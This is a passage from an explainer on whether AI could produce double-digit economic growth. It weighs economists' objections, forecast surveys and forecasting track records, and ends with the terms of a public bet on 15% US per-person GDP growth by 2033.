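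**People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. If automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows 20% a year, they add ten percentage points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 10%, the same output growth adds two points. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and relational goods, such as nursery teaching, which people value partly because a human provides them.

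Pascual Restrepo replies by separating bottleneck work, which is the work output can't keep growing without, from all other work, which he calls supplementary. In his model of an economy with artificial general intelligence, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing power grows. People might still prefer human nursery teachers, but that wouldn't hold back the rest of the economy. But the result describes the long run and assumes AI that can do everything growth requires, so it doesn't rule out slow growth over the next 15 years.

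**Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest.** In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle objects that economic studies of AI rarely ask what the extra productivity would be for. Growth comes from meeting people's needs, so AI has to provide things they want. Falling wages could weaken demand further. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45% by 2030.

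The owners of capital would receive the rest, and they could spend it on building more machines. This is the strongest answer to this objection, since investment is also demand, but it depends on whether the owners choose to invest. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Firms would also have little reason to build the machines if they expected weak sales.

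**AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy too much value.** This is probably the weakest of the five obstacles. To reduce growth from 10% to 5%, attacks would have to cut output by about 5% of GDP in one year, or roughly $1.5 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. To reduce growth by as much the next year, they would have to cut output by a further 5%. Defenders would have AI too. Fear could do more harm than the attacks if it led banks, hospitals and power companies to keep AI agents out of their systems.

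**AI has to make technology improve explosively by automating research.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. The reply is that AI could increase research effort much faster than this. Doubling every 13 years requires growth of only 5.5% a year, and investment in AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Whether that would be enough depends on how far extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

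AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* adds the broader objection that economists simplify their models to explain ordinary economies. The further they take a model from those conditions, the more likely a previously harmless simplification is to produce a badly wrong answer. This is a reason to distrust predictions of infinite output, but models calibrated on slow growth could also predict too little growth.

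The five conditions for double-digit growth are not independent, so meeting all of them is less unlikely than it looks. If each had an independent 70% chance, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But AI that automated research could also design better robots, which would make fast automation more likely. A short burst of double-digit growth also doesn't require automated research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% even though faster research contributes very little. Moll and Imas's argument is stronger for lasting growth than for a short burst.

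### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect even less than Moll and Imas. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, people with excellent forecasting records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, while official forecasts are closer to 2%.

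Survey respondents also answered questions about a scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. It can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and factory work. This is close to human-level AI with robots included, so the answers are unusually direct evidence about the interval.

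In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year. That would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. If the interval ends when growth reaches 10%, most of them therefore expect it to last more than 20 years, or never to end.

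Their reasons included slow diffusion, an ageing population, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. These are good reasons to doubt a quick change, but less convincing reasons for growth to stay at 3.5% for 20 years after robots can do nearly all factory work, because robots could also help build power stations and chip plants. Some respondents may not have fully accepted the scenario they were asked to imagine. Others expected it to lead to war, social collapse or large numbers of people leaving work.

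| Forecast | Growth per year | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Median in each group surveyed | 2.5% | Respondents' overall expectation |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% | Reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% | Possible effect of powerful AI |
| GATE, standard settings | 30% | By 2035 |
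| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | Possible in the decade ahead |

Some of these are expectations and others are possibilities, so the range exaggerates the disagreement a little. Cunningham's larger collection also mixes different kinds of estimates. Its figures for extra annual growth range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (GATE), but some measure TFP and others GDP, and Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI.

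Cunningham thinks economists and AI insiders disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this in their survey by separating beliefs about the pace of progress from beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI. Beliefs about the economic effects explained more of the difference in long-run forecasts.

Discussion has done little to bring the sides together. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports a median answer of 25% among the AI experts and 5% among the superforecasters. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the AI experts' did not change. In a follow-up study,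 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the opposing case, but their forecasts still did not converge. The article suggests that the arguments on both sides are too weak to outweigh people's prior beliefs.

### Forecasters who were wrong about AI

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

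Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company taking in only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion. Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median predictions for several benchmarks were close to the results. On a very hard mathematics test, for example, the median prediction was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

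Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP by now. If capabilities improved much faster than they expected but GDP grew no faster, then each improvement must have been worth less to the economy than they thought, or its effects must take longer to arrive. Either explanation makes rapid growth harder to argue for.

Faster progress should still make the interval start sooner, and it should make the rapid scenario more likely than the 14% that economists gave it. But a higher probability would hardly change their growth forecasts. If it rose from 14% to 50%, expected growth would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%, assuming the survey's medians are close to averages. These economists would expect a transformation only if they changed their minds about how very capable AI affects an economy.

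Revenue is closer to economic output than a mathematics score is, so the surprise in revenue matters more. Customers found more uses worth paying for than forecasters expected. Yet $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and spending on AI can replace other spending. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would exceed 2% of today's world output in 2029. By then, the benefits customers were paying for should be much harder to miss in national statistics.

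### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money on the long interval. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, is about whether, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person will have grown by at least 15% within a year. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each on the same side. Moll bet $40,000 that it will not, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000.

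MacAskill, who is betting on fast growth, wins four times his stake if it happens, so he breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. He should take the bet if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Moll should take it if he thinks the chance is lower, so neither has to believe the 20% figure.

For the fast-growth side to win, GDP per person in some quarter through the end of 2033 must be at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. This rule excludes growth that only makes up for a recession. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 108 within a year, it would have grown by 20% but would be only 8% above its previous peak.

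The parties settle the bet using the official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, counting only human beings as people. The bet ends as soon as a qualifying quarter appears. If the first figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions do not change the result. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and no one holds the money in escrow.

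The threshold is so high that Moll could win the bet even if he were wrong about growth. If GDP per person grew by 12% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would more than double, but MacAskill's side would still lose. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues might not easily settle the bet, because its 15.4% is total GDP growth. If the population grew by 0.4%, GDP per person would grow by 14.9%.

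Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. A burst of growth in the late 2030s would come too late for MacAskill's bet but could still win Barnett's.
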